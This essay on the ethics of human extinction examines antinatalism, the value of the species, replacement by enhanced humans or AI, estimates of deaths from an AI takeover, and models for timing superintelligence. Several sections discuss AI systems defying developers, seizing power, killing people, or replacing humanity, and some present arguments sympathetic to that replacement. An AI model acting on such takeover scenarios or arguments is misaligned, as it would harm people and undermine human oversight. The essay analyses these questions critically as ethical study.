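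A sceptical reader will find this argument ingenious but doubt that it can establish much on its own, for two good reasons. First, eighty years of posterity have already followed the death of a soldier who died for its sake in 1944, and if only an endless posterity could redeem his death, then nothing could, since humanity will end one day. Second, it is hard to believe that his death obliges a woman to bear a child she doesn't want. Perhaps the dead have a claim that we should not give up the future on a whim, but a generation could meet that claim by thinking carefully before choosing to have no children.

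### Humanity for its own sake

Frick agrees that possible people have no claim to exist, but thinks the end of humanity would still be a loss because humanity has final value. In *On the survival of humanity* he finds this value in human capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. On this view, something of great value disappears when the last human dies, and the loss falls on humanity itself, even if she and all her contemporaries die contented at 95.

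Frick's view need not be very demanding for people who don't want children. If 44,000 people were enough to keep humanity going, only about one person in 180,000 would need to have children, and the reason to do so could be quite weak as long as that many people didn't mind. The view would put pressure on individuals only if almost nobody wanted children, which is what this case assumes.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that any view that adds a value of humanity itself to the value of people's lives will inevitably face conflicts between the two, and has no plausible way to settle them. Suppose humanity could last for 1,000 generations with a wellbeing of 90 each, or for 2,000 generations with a wellbeing of 40 each. Total wellbeing is 90,000 in the shorter history and 80,000 in the longer one. If the value of humanity is enough to favour the longer history,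 people live much worse lives so that humanity can last. If it is never enough, it is hard to see what difference it makes. Fanciullo prefers to base the case against extinction on the welfare of future lives alone, which avoids this conflict.

That is the most serious objection to Frick, but it isn't decisive. People often weigh different kinds of value against each other without a formula, and Frick, who wants a flourishing humanity, could say that lives at 40 don't qualify. Counting only welfare also has a problem. In the abstract of a paper, given by Queen's University, Owen Clifton notes that a dystopia may contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia if enough people live in it. If only the sum matters, it would be worse for humanity to miss the dystopia. Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity, which is close to what Frick has in mind, gives a better account.

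### People who would welcome it

A few philosophers think that a childless last generation would be good. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) defines antinatalism as the position that a future in which humans go extinct is morally better than one in which they survive for a very long time. If we must always choose the better outcome, antinatalism implies that we must choose extinction.

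The best-known argument for having no more children is David Benatar's in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). A person who exists has pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad, while a person who never exists has neither. Benatar counts the absence of pain as good, but the absence of pleasure as merely not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. He concludes that never existing is better, however happy the life would have been. He accepts extinction only if people stop having children and die naturally, not if they are killed. On his view, the beneficiaries are the possible people, who escape the harm of being born.

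Benatar applies different standards to pleasure and pain. He counts the absence of pain as good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure as bad only when somebody is deprived of it. This asymmetry would explain why many people think there is a stronger reason to avoid creating a miserable child than to create a happy one. But it would also make eighty wonderful years with a single stubbed toe worse than no life at all, which is hard to accept even if the asymmetry explains the common view.

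Handfield mentions another theory with a similar result, which judges a population by its worst-off member. One more child cannot improve the worst life that anyone has had so far, and might turn out to have an even worse one, so it is nearly always safer not to have the child. Others might welcome extinction for the sake of other species. Lenman observes that an appeal to biodiversity works badly as an argument for keeping humans, since humans are doing so much to reduce it. Handfield doubts that biodiversity has value for its own sake, because then it would be desirable to bring back the dinosaurs. (Not everyone will find this absurd.)

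Handfield takes a middle position. He assumes for the sake of argument that good lives make the world better, but adds that sufficiently bad lives make it worse. If the eleventh generation in the table had private goods of −50 instead of 80, the four generations before it would still gain 20 units in total from its existence, but the overall total would fall by 30. The tenth generation would have a strong personal reason to have children and a stronger impartial reason not to. Handfield thinks that humanity is almost certain to face this conflict if it lasts long enough. A few terrible centuries would not create it, because later generations might recover. But the Earth will become too hot for humans long before the Sun engulfs it in about five billion years, and moving to other stars would only postpone the problem. Eventually every possible future will be grim, and Handfield fears that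 people will be slow to recognize this because they will so badly want successors.

Handfield's advice for those distant people is sensible. He also claims that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are the partial ones, which come from each generation's own attachments and projects. That is harder to accept for people living now. Even in the table, the eleventh generation brings 80 units to its own members and only 20 to everyone else. Humanity may have millions of good years left before the conflict arises. On the optimistic theories that he grants for the sake of argument, the lives in those years would far outweigh the disappointment of being last.

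### Removing the harm to the living

As usually described, the case of a generation that chooses to be the last includes early deaths, because its members would grow old without younger people. By 2075, about half of the people now alive should still be living. The youngest would be about 50, and more than half would be 65 or over. Twenty years later, anyone driving an ambulance would be about 70 or older. Pensions, hospitals and farms would fail well before the last people died, and many would die younger than people do now.

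Handfield's treatment of disasters also applies to a miserable final generation. Its misery gives us a reason to relieve it, which is different from a reason to prolong the species. Another generation of children would help its parents, but would then face old age with nobody to help it. To test what harm extinction itself adds, we therefore have to imagine a case without this misery. In this case, machines do the nursing and grow the food. Everyone has agreed to have no children, and nobody regrets it. People have finished the projects that mattered most to them and have taken up others that will end when they die. The last few thousand live near one another so that they don't die alone.

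Anyone who holds an equivalence view should now find nothing bad left, which makes this case a fair test of whether they really hold it. Many people will still feel that something is missing, which could be the possible people who never live or the species itself. Handfield separates these with a thought experiment. One human population about the size of New York's dies out fairly soon, while another about the size of that of Swindon, an English town, lasts many times longer. The same number of people live in each history, and their lives are equally good. With eight million people in New York and 200,000 in Swindon, the Swindon history would have to be forty times as long. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history.

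If he is right, how long the species exists has no value of its own, and the clean case is missing the additional lives. Schell would presumably have chosen Swindon, since he wanted humanity to be spread out over time. Frick might choose it too, because he thinks keeping humanity going matters more than making it numerous. Handfield concedes that it is very hard to argue about such things without assuming the answer. Both of his histories also contain humans, so someone could be indifferent between them and still think it matters that humans exist at all.

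In a variant of McMahan's second planet, eight billion extra people could either live there now, at the same time as us, with no births on either planet afterwards, or live here after we have gone. If their lives would be equally good, a person who cares only about how many people get to live should be indifferent. Most of us would probably want them to come after us, but the reason may be that they could finish our work and remember us, which people on a distant planet could not. In that case we would want heirs, as Scheffler says we do, rather than a longer history of *Homo sapiens*.

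## Replacement by enhanced humans or AI

Heirs need not belong to *Homo sapiens*. People might alter their descendants until these are a different species, leave the Earth to artificial intelligence, or lose it to an AI that takes it by force. Civilisation could then carry on in other hands, whereas an asteroid or a childless last generation would leave nobody to continue it. What the people now alive lose depends on how the change happens:

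| What happens | What is lost, killing reading | What is lost, any-cause reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change: over many generations, descendants become another species | Species only | People and species |
| Peaceful handover: humans stop having children, live out their lives and leave the world to AI | Species only | People and species |
| Violent takeover: AI kills everyone | People and species | People and species |
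| Forced displacement: AI seizes power but lets humans live | Neither | People only |

The any-cause column assumes that nobody cures ageing. In the bottom row, humans also lose control of their future, which is a serious loss but a different one from extinction or the death of everyone now alive.

### When descendants stop being human

According to Gyngell's *Enhancing the Species* (2012), biologists have at least 26 definitions of a species, and two of them imply opposite conclusions about gradual change. The biological species concept defines a species as a set of populations whose members breed, or could breed, with one another but not with outsiders. From this, Gyngell infers that the human species will have ended once no living organism could reproduce with present-day humans.

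Suppose that parents make small changes to their children's genes in every generation, and that two people can have fertile children together only if they are born at most forty generations apart. If a generation is 25 years, people born today are compatible with people born up to a thousand years from now. Our species therefore ends in about 1,100 years, when the last of that fortieth generation dies. Nobody alive then would notice, because everyone could still have children with their contemporaries. By the same test, people born 500 years from now would expect their species to last 500 years longer than ours. Under the biological species concept, the date of extinction therefore depends on whose species we are asking about.

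The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks enhanced people could become a separate species much sooner, because they and unenhanced people might have so little in common that neither group would consider the other as partners. But that doesn't seem enough to make them separate species. Two religious communities that never intermarry are still one species, since their members could have children together. And as long as some people remain unenhanced, *Homo sapiens* continues alongside its successors.

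The evolutionary species concept instead defines a species as a line of ancestors and descendants that stays separate from other lines. On this definition, gradual change does not end a species as long as the line continues, however different its later members are from its earlier ones.

Agar cares about the biological species because he thinks some experiences have value only for creatures with our abilities. A descendant with a far more powerful mind might hear a Bach fugue as we hear a nursery rhyme. Gyngell objects that, on Agar's view, chimpanzees with the chance to become human would have no reason to take it. Agar could accept this and say that each kind of creature is right to value its own kind of life, but anyone who thinks human life is objectively better than a chimpanzee's will find that hard to believe.

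Genetic enhancement could also help individuals but endanger the species. Gyngell's example is the peppered moth. Before the Industrial Revolution, most of these moths were pale, which hid them against pale bark, and birds ate a larger share of the dark ones. Turning the dark moths pale would have made them safer. But soot later blackened the trees, and a population without dark moths would have been more likely to die out. If all parents chose the same genes to keep their children healthy, humanity might likewise lose genetic variety that it later needed. The danger is smaller for humans than for moths, since humans adapt mainly through culture.

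### Terminal, final and normative extinction

In Salon (2023), Émile Torres defines terminal extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Final extinction happens if the species disappears and leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if it has successors but they lack some attribute or capacity they ought to have.

A violent takeover and a peaceful handover are both terminal extinctions, and under the biological species concept, so is gradual change. None of them is a final extinction. Whether they are normative extinctions depends on what the successors are like and what the person judging them considers essential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a society with advanced technology and no conscious beings. Anyone who thinks that value requires experience would call this a normative extinction, however long the machines kept running.

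Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that two people can both oppose "human extinction" and want opposite things. One wants *Homo sapiens* to last, while the other wants only to avoid final extinction and may even look forward to something better taking our place. By the first person's definition, the second is then an advocate of extinction.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, applies broad definitions of humanity to AI. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and a superintelligent AI made on Earth would seem to qualify. If it killed every human being, humanity in this sense would still exist. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also count non-biological descendants as human, provided that their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under these broad definitions,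 Torres likens such an event to genocide rather than to the killing of all humanity.

On an equivalence view, which Torres holds, the quality of the successors makes no difference. If an AI killed everyone with drones and engineered diseases, nothing it built afterward would make the killing less horrific. Successors matter only on a further-loss view, because they might preserve some of what would otherwise disappear.

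### The case for a peaceful handover

A few philosophers would welcome replacement. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humans should bring about their own extinction to make room for them. He assumes that artificial minds can match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that designers can leave out human failings such as cruelty, arbitrary prejudice and ageing.

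Shiller starts from the principle, which many people accept, that a small gain for us doesn't justify a far greater loss for future generations, even if our choice changes who they will be. A polluter can't excuse the pollution by saying that its victims would otherwise never have been born. As with climate policy in Karnofsky's dialogue, the complaint must be that the polluter brought about a worse-off population when a better-off one was possible. Shiller thinks the same complaint applies to anyone who could greatly improve the lives of future generations with little sacrifice and doesn't. He concludes that if the best way to improve those lives is to have artificial children instead of biological ones, we should do that.

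Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have few children or none, and the last humans would live alongside artificial heirs who could nurse them in old age and take over their projects. This removes much of what is sad about a childless last generation. He also doesn't want to stop anyone having children, and calls replacement the "good and decent thing" to do without insisting that it is a duty. If people were free to have children, the species would probably survive, because a few tens of thousands of willing parents would be enough. His argument requires most of the Earth's resources to go to artificial creatures, which a small human minority would hardly prevent.

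Some readers will object that a life without failings or obstacles would be shallow. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures obstacles and imperfections too.

His assumption about consciousness is more vulnerable. Suppose the Earth can support ten billion humans whose lives rate 7 out of 10, or ten billion artificial creatures whose lives rate 9 if they are conscious and 0 if they aren't. Replacement has the higher expected value only if the chance that they are conscious is above about 78 per cent. If the same resources could support ten times as many artificial creatures, a chance of about 8 per cent would be enough. Few people would think it right to replace humanity when there was about a 92 per cent chance that its successors felt nothing.

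Shiller's argument also requires that we lose little by being replaced. The loss is small for someone who cares about comfort and company, but not for someone like Frick, who thinks that humanity has value for its own sake.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, regard artificial successors as a last resort. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should therefore preserve humanity. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who measures a thing's importance by how much it contributes to the total value around it. By this measure, if nothing beyond Earth has value, life here has cosmic importance, and human life has the most.

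But if climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity anyway, Lavazza and Vilaça would try to save part of that value by building humanoid robots. Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother prepares a robot to replace her seriously ill daughter. Each robot would learn one person's memories, habits and tastes. The robots would probably not be conscious, but they could behave morally. They might eventually restart life from chemicals and steer its evolution towards beings like us.

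That last possibility makes the robots similar to the Southampton crystal, except that they could act on the instructions themselves. Without that possibility, it is hard to see what value would be left on a planet where nobody felt anything. The robots also wouldn't save the people they copied, since the daughter would still be dead even if a perfect imitation of her comforted her mother.

The claim about intrinsic value also gives only limited support for preserving *Homo sapiens* in particular. If humans matter because they are sentient, conscious and rational, then Shiller's creatures would matter for the same reasons, and we would have no grounds for preferring ourselves. A defense of our species has to appeal to something only humans have, such as the experiences Agar describes. Lavazza and Vilaça even allow that a superintelligent AI that destroyed us might be a "super-successor",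 because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and later had both good and bad descendants.

### AIs as descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". By "genes" he means whatever parts of us determine how we and our descendants behave, and he thinks most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music and law, and those AIs will pass them on to the AIs they help to build. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange ones, so Hanson thinks it is an evolutionary mistake to fight AIs for being strange. He compares it to forbidding anyone to leave the Earth in case people in space one day outnumber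 those at home.

People don't have to want what natural selection favors, as the use of contraception shows. The family tie between humans and AIs is also weaker than Hanson suggests. A child has half of each parent's DNA, whereas an AI has none, and its cultural inheritance comes from some people far more than others. Because almost nobody would be an ancestor of the AIs, one of Hanson's readers asked how people would feel if everyone on Earth were going to descend from a single family from another culture. Parents with good reason to think their child would murder them could also reasonably worry about it before the child was born.

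*Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* sets out Hanson's charge of prejudice in steps. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks they are wrong on both points. If they are wrong, the extra fear is just partiality towards one's own group. The paper identifies Hanson's claim that they are wrong as the disputed step, and calling the fear a prejudice assumes that claim is true before anyone has settled how AIs will behave.

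### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who coined the word "shumanity" for the humans now alive, directed his 2025 argument at effective altruists who want to delay AI. They say that extinction would destroy nearly all the value of the future, so that even a slight reduction in the risk is worth more than getting AI's benefits sooner. Barnett answers in four steps:

1. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, and with it everything good that might have come later.
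2. An AI that killed everyone would still exist. It could go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies, full of minds that matter as much as ours.
3. Both events would kill eight billion people, which would be a terrible disaster.
4. Only the asteroid would also cause the astronomical further loss. Someone who attributes that loss to the AI takeover too is therefore giving special value to the human species, which an impartial utilitarian has no reason to do.

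On Sagan's estimate of future lives, the asteroid kills eight billion people and prevents 500 trillion future lives. If the AIs' lives fully replace those 500 trillion, the only loss from the takeover is the eight billion people killed. Barnett says repeatedly that this would still be a devastating tragedy and that he doesn't want an AI to replace him. He denies only that preventing it justifies almost any sacrifice by people now alive, including forgoing medical treatments that AI might bring sooner.

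He also compares a takeover with ordinary generational replacement. The comparison works best if death from any cause counts as a loss, because if only killing counts, the takeover is a loss but generational replacement is not.

Barnett's third step is surely right. His fourth is right about some people, but it doesn't remove the astronomical stakes for an impartial utilitarian. Suppose she expects an AI civilisation to be worth 99 per cent as much as a human one. The missing 1 per cent is worth five trillion lives, 625 times as many as the takeover kills. If she expects it to be worth 101 per cent as much, she should think the gain justifies murdering eight billion people. Barnett recommends suspending judgement, because AI civilisation could turn out better or worse than ours. But anyone who maximises expected value needs some estimate of how the two compare, and treating them as exactly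 equal is itself an estimate.

### Replies to Barnett

Some of Barnett's critics think the successors might have no experiences. He answers that many effective altruists believe consciousness depends on how a mind processes information, in which case AIs could have it. He also thinks economic pressure will produce AIs with complex preferences, and that the usual arguments for fearing AI already assume this. This conflates two kinds of preferences. An AI could have the kind that makes it dangerous without the kind that makes its life valuable, just as a chess program can pursue victory relentlessly without experiencing anything. The critic who asked whether a thermostat has preferences was making roughly this point.

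The successors might also be conscious but care about nothing worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the LessWrong founder, predicts that a superintelligent AI that wiped out humanity would not want other happy minds around, or even want to be happy itself. He has said that his view doesn't depend on preserving biological humans. So at least one of the best-known people who fear AI doesn't have the preference Barnett describes. He fears normative extinction, and his concern would disappear if the successors were good enough.

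How the AIs took over would be evidence about this. An AI that killed eight billion people when it could have spared them would have shown how little it cared about other minds, which makes it less likely that its civilisation would be kind. The evidence isn't conclusive, since human conquerors have massacred whole peoples and left descendants who lived good lives. Still, a peaceful handover to carefully designed AIs is more likely to produce worthy successors than a violent takeover, and Barnett's argument has to hold for a violent takeover.

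Another reply is that we can judge a future only by our values, which AIs probably won't share, so by our standards an AI future will probably be worse. Barnett asks whose values these are, since individuals, generations and the species as a whole want different things. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. His opponents answer that each generation shares much of its biology and culture with the next, and that it would be terrible if our grandchildren cared about almost nothing we care about. Barnett says real AIs will learn from human data, so they won't be completely alien to us. That is a fair point, but an AI can learn to describe human values accurately without adopting them.

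The simplest reply is to admit the preference. One critic said that he would rather have a human civilisation than an AI civilisation that had killed all of humanity, and that this mattered a good deal to him. Another added that the living have inherited obligations to the generations just before and after them, and have no right to trade away their successors' influence to AIs. Barnett concedes that such partiality is not irrational, but says it isn't impartial utilitarianism. He is himself partial to his family, his friends and many other people now alive. Both sides therefore admit to some partiality, and they disagree about whether it makes sense to extend it to a species.

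Barnett doubts that most people care about preserving the human species for its own sake. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets a hundred extra years in a utopia, then dies painlessly and leaves the world to sentient aliens. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the utopia. They probably would, but this shows only that they wouldn't accept enormous suffering and give up a century of good life to preserve the species. In a fairer test, everyone now alive would have the same ordinary life in both cases, followed by either humans or equally happy aliens. Choosing the humans would show some concern for the species, but not how much.

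### How many people a takeover would kill

Barnett's comparison with an asteroid assumes that a takeover would kill everyone, but it might not. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is closer to 50 per cent than to 99. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers the case where AIs that defy their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He expects about half of the people then living to die, and puts the chance that everyone dies at about 25 per cent, but he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

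He considers three ways people might die. AIs might kill them to win or keep power. They might build industry so fast that it destroys the conditions for human life, for example by boiling the oceans. Or they might want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, which he thinks is unlikely.

Runaway industry would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. But Greenblatt thinks that sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. Very slight concern for humans might therefore be enough, as might the prospect of compensation from some other civilisation that cared about them. He puts the chance that such weak motives exist and are sufficient at about 70 per cent, and the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15 per cent. The other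 two causes bring the total to about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of takeovers, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which in today's population would mean 2.8 billion deaths and 5.2 billion survivors.

Greenblatt defines extinction by whether people survive rather than whether the species does. If everyone agreed to have their brain scanned and live on as a computer simulation, he would count no deaths and no extinction, though *Homo sapiens* would be gone on the biological test. He also doesn't count it as extinction if humans knowingly choose to become very inhuman beings. His 25 per cent may therefore understate the chance that a takeover ends the species.

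One critic questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise care a little about humans and still have a better use for every galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, like that of people who wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That kind of concern would save us, but nobody knows whether AIs would have it. Greenblatt had put the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent. In a later comment he raised his estimate to about 35 per cent, this time for the deaths of more than half of humanity.

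Others think the fight for power is the greater danger. Leaders of human coups usually kill few people, partly because they want a population to rule. An AI wouldn't need one, and if it were only slightly cleverer than humanity, it might release a lethal virus to prevent a counter-attack. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI that built up control slowly might never need to kill so many people.

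Another critic expects a takeover to kill either very few people or almost everyone, because humans who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. The critic compares this to fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board. The critic estimates a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leaves no humans or only a tiny number in zoo-like captivity, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of humanity, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent.

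From this the critic calculates that a takeover would kill an expected 89 per cent of people. The critic seems to count every future with less than 1 per cent dead as one without a takeover. If 20 of the 63 percentage points given to those futures were takeovers that killed almost no one, the figure would fall to about 58 per cent, not far from Greenblatt's. The critic's worst category also combines extinction with the zoo. Almost everyone now alive would die in either case, but a zoo with enough breeding pairs would preserve the species.

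Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, whether an AI takeover would kill 25 per cent of humanity or 90 per cent shouldn't much affect what people do. He notes that even a takeover without extinction would leave humans powerless and probably make the future much less good. That position is sensible for someone who cares mostly about the far future and doesn't share Barnett's optimism about AI civilisation. For someone who counts only the people now alive, the difference is 5.2 billion lives, which could determine whether building such an AI is worth the risk.

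## When to build superintelligence

Superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might take over and kill billions of people. It might also cure ageing, which will otherwise kill nearly everyone now alive. Anyone deciding how soon to build it has to weigh the chance that everyone dies suddenly against the near-certainty that each person dies later. Two people can agree on every probability and still prefer launch dates decades apart if one counts only the people now alive and the other cares only about the species.

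### Safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He supposes that our local supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. Every century of delay would then mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds as simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

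Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts every possible life should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict, even though delay loses part of the future. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future will last one billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years.

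The paper also considers person-affecting utilitarians. If none of the six billion people then alive would live to see the galaxies settled, sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each of them. Bostrom put this in the same range as poverty and disease, very important but not overriding. However, he thought it rash to put the chance below 1 per cent that breakthroughs would let some of them live long enough to benefit, perhaps for billions of years. A person-affecting utilitarian who accepts this wants both humanity and the people now alive to survive, so she has a reason for speed that the other utilitarian doesn't have.

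### An operation on a dying patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzes the question quantitatively from a person-affecting perspective. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

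In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. (This is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age.) If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that launching kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

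(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after it. It gives these limits:

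| A year of life after launch, compared with now | Highest risk, if people then live 1,400 years | Highest risk, if they then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good | 94% | None |
| Equally good | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

Because these figures are averages, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56 at a 96 per cent risk, even though everyone will almost certainly die at once. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, because it shows only that launching would raise life expectancy.

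The 60-year column is more troubling than the 97 per cent figure. In that column, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42 even with a 30 per cent risk of human extinction. Someone who counts only expected years of life for people now alive should accept that risk in return for two extra years each. Few people would, and anyone who refuses must care about something besides the average length of existing lives.

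### How long to wait

People could also build superintelligence later, when researchers have had time to make it safer. Bostrom assumes that each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks continuously at a rate r, people now alive have the highest life expectancy if the launch happens after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or at once if this is zero or less. Waiting another year lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die during the year who might have lived for centuries. The best moment to launch is when the second effect overtakes the first.

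| Chance that launching now would kill everyone | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | At once | At once | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | At once | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | At once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are warranted when safety work goes at a moderate pace. If it goes very fast, a short wait is enough. If it goes very slowly, a long wait reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, unless the starting risk is extreme.

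Bostrom then adds three complications. Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is, and a discount rate of 3 per cent a year makes the distant centuries count for much less. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. And most people wouldn't stake their remaining years on a coin toss that might double them, so he lets each additional year count for somewhat less than the one before. Adding these one at a time, with safety work removing 10 per cent of the risk a year, gives these waits:

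| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| And additional years worth less | About 1 year | About 8.5 years |

The prospect of a better life after launch raises the acceptable risk only so far. With these discount and safety rates, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34 per cent. Above that, people who want to reach such a life should still wait for the risk to fall.

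All these waits assume a constant death rate, which makes delay look worse than it is. To get a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom has to set the rate at 2.5 per cent a year, or about 206 million deaths. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75 per cent of the people now alive, because most of them are still far from old age. On the UN's projections, their death rate won't reach 2.5 per cent for about four decades. With their actual death rates, the basic model's wait for a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress rises from eight months to about nine years. For a 50 per cent risk, it rises from nine years to about sixteen. Bostrom's method is sound, but with these death rates it supports much longer waits than his tables suggest.

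He also expects safety work to progress unevenly. Until the most advanced systems exist, researchers can study only their predecessors. Once those systems exist, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very little. A pause is therefore most useful just before deployment, and in some of his models it is even worth hurrying to reach that stage. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause in his models often lasts from a few months to a few years.

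Tests could make the pause more useful. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This only works if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

### The same risk, two launch dates

Suppose the chance that launching now would kill everyone is 50 per cent, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Suppose also that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction a year until a successful superintelligence puts an end to them. Using Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent, the best launch date for people now alive is very different from the best one for the species:

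| | Best for people now alive | Best for the species |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before launch | 9 years | 64 years |
| Risk of extinction at launch | 32% | 2% |
| Chance that the species survives | 68% | 92% |
| Expected remaining life of people now alive | About 770 years | About 290 years |

Someone who cares only about the survival of the species should keep waiting as long as each year of delay reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases the danger from other sources. That increase is their only reason to launch. Most people now alive would be dead by the 64th year, but someone with this view wouldn't count those deaths as a reason to launch sooner.

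With the actual death rate, people now alive would want to wait longer than nine years, so the gap would be smaller but still decades long. If an AI that killed everyone went on to build a worthwhile civilisation, the gap would also shrink for someone like Barnett, but not for someone who wants *Homo sapiens* to last.

### What a year's delay costs

The main trade-off in delaying superintelligence is between the deaths that occur in the meantime and a lower risk that it kills everyone. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of those alive. If superintelligence either kills everyone or ends all deaths the moment it arrives, a year's delay breaks even in lives if it cuts the risk of universal death by about 0.75 percentage points.

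The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. If the risk is 20 per cent, a year's delay has to lower it by about 0.6 points, to 19.4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, the delay has to lower it by 0.74 points, which is more than a third of the risk. Delay is therefore easier to justify for people who think AI is very dangerous, even if they care only about those now alive.

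The assumption that superintelligence would end all deaths at once is very generous. If it prevented only half of them, the cut in takeover risk needed to justify a year's delay would be about half as large. A slow rollout of new treatments makes less difference than one might expect, because a year's delay would push the whole rollout back by a year. A takeover might not kill everyone, which would raise the required cut. If it killed half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt guesses, the delay would have to cut the chance of a takeover by roughly 1.5 percentage points.

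Up to 8 per cent of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, and about half during a fifty-year one. A fifty-year ban therefore breaks even only if it lowers the risk by about 50 percentage points.

This sum uses the any-cause reading. On the killing reading, no deaths count against the delay, so any reduction in the risk justifies waiting. Waiting is also justified for someone who cares only about the survival of the species, provided the reduction is larger than the extinction risk from other causes during the extra year. On the any-cause reading, the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay is one in 133 for people now alive, compared with about one in a billion in *Astronomical Waste*.

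In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If a slowdown delayed superintelligence by one or two years, and superintelligence would have ended death, 62 to 124 million more people would die. To be worthwhile for people now alive, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of universal death by up to 0.75 percentage points, and a two-year delay by up to 1.5. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, but anyone who puts it at 10 per cent or more and expects an extra year to remove a tenth of it should find a one-year delay worthwhile. If only the survival of the species mattered, any net reduction in the risk of extinction would be enough to justify the slowdown.

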